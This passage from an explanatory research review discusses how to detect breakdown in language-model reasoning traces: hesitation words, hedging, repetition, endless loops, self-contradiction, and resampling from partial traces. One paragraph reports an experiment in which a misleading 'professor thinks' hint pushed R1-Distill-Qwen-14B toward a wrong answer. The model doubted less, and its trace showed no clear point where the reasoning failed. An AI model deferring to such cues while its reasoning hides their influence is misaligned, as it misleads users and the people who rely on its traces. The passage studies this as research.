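Resampling takes a lot of compute and requires a model that can continue from a partial trace. Recognising breakdown from the wording of the trace would take much less compute, but the evidence that this works is mixed.

The word "Wait" is a poor sign of either recovery or breakdown. Hägele and colleagues counted it to see whether self-correction might explain the small benefit of larger reasoning budgets, but the count was clearly linked to error-incoherence only on MMLU, and they didn't pursue the question. Feng and colleagues used a broader measure, the share of each trace that a model spent reviewing earlier steps. Traces with more review were less accurate for most models, but more accurate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics.

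A trace can also contain few doubts because something has pushed the model towards a wrong answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked. "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often with the hint than without it. When the researchers copied parts of the misled traces into prompts without the hint, the wrong answer usually became gradually more likely as they copied more sentences, and no single sentence stood out as the point where the reasoning failed.

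Hedging and repetition are somewhat better signs. Wang compared right and wrong traces while controlling for the question, the model and trace length, since longer traces have more room for hedging and repetition. On the visual puzzles of H-ARC, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedging expressions, such as "hmm" or "actually", per 1,000 characters. On the Cortes questions about relations, the share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces.

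Both findings are averages, so they don't show that a particular trace with a lot of hedging or repetition is wrong. Hedging can express real doubt, and repetition can come from restating a result before using it. Like Wang's other results, these findings are also limited because the traces for each question come from different models and there were very few errors on Cortes.

An endless loop is the clearest sign of breakdown, and software can detect it easily. If a model writes 5,000 words of ordinary reasoning and then repeats the same 40 words 500 times, about 80 per cent of the five-word sequences in its trace will be repeats. The model will also usually run out of tokens before it answers. Leaving out these unfinished attempts, as Hassid and colleagues did, hides the breakdown. Scoring them as wrong makes it appear as bias if the model loops on every attempt, and partly as variance if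 it loops on only some.

Endless loops are unlikely to explain the GPQA results for the commercial models in "Hot Mess". A model that looped until it ran out of tokens couldn't have finished with a readable list of probabilities, and badly formatted outputs were rare. Shorter loops that the model got out of could still have contributed.

Self-contradiction is also strong evidence of breakdown when the final answer conflicts with the model's own working, as in the physics example. A contradiction in the middle of a trace is weaker evidence, because the model may correct it later. The model may also reach the right answer without correcting the text, as Gemma usually did with inserted mistakes in school mathematics.

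Resampling can show whether a suspicious passage made a correct answer less likely. A researcher could mark loops, contradictions and uncorrected mistakes in a random set of traces, without knowing which answers were right, and then generate continuations from just before and just after each passage. If the model succeeded 80 per cent of the time from before a loop but only 30 per cent from after it, the loop would be a breakdown. If it succeeded 80 per cent of the time from both points, the model would have recovered and the loop would only have used extra tokens.
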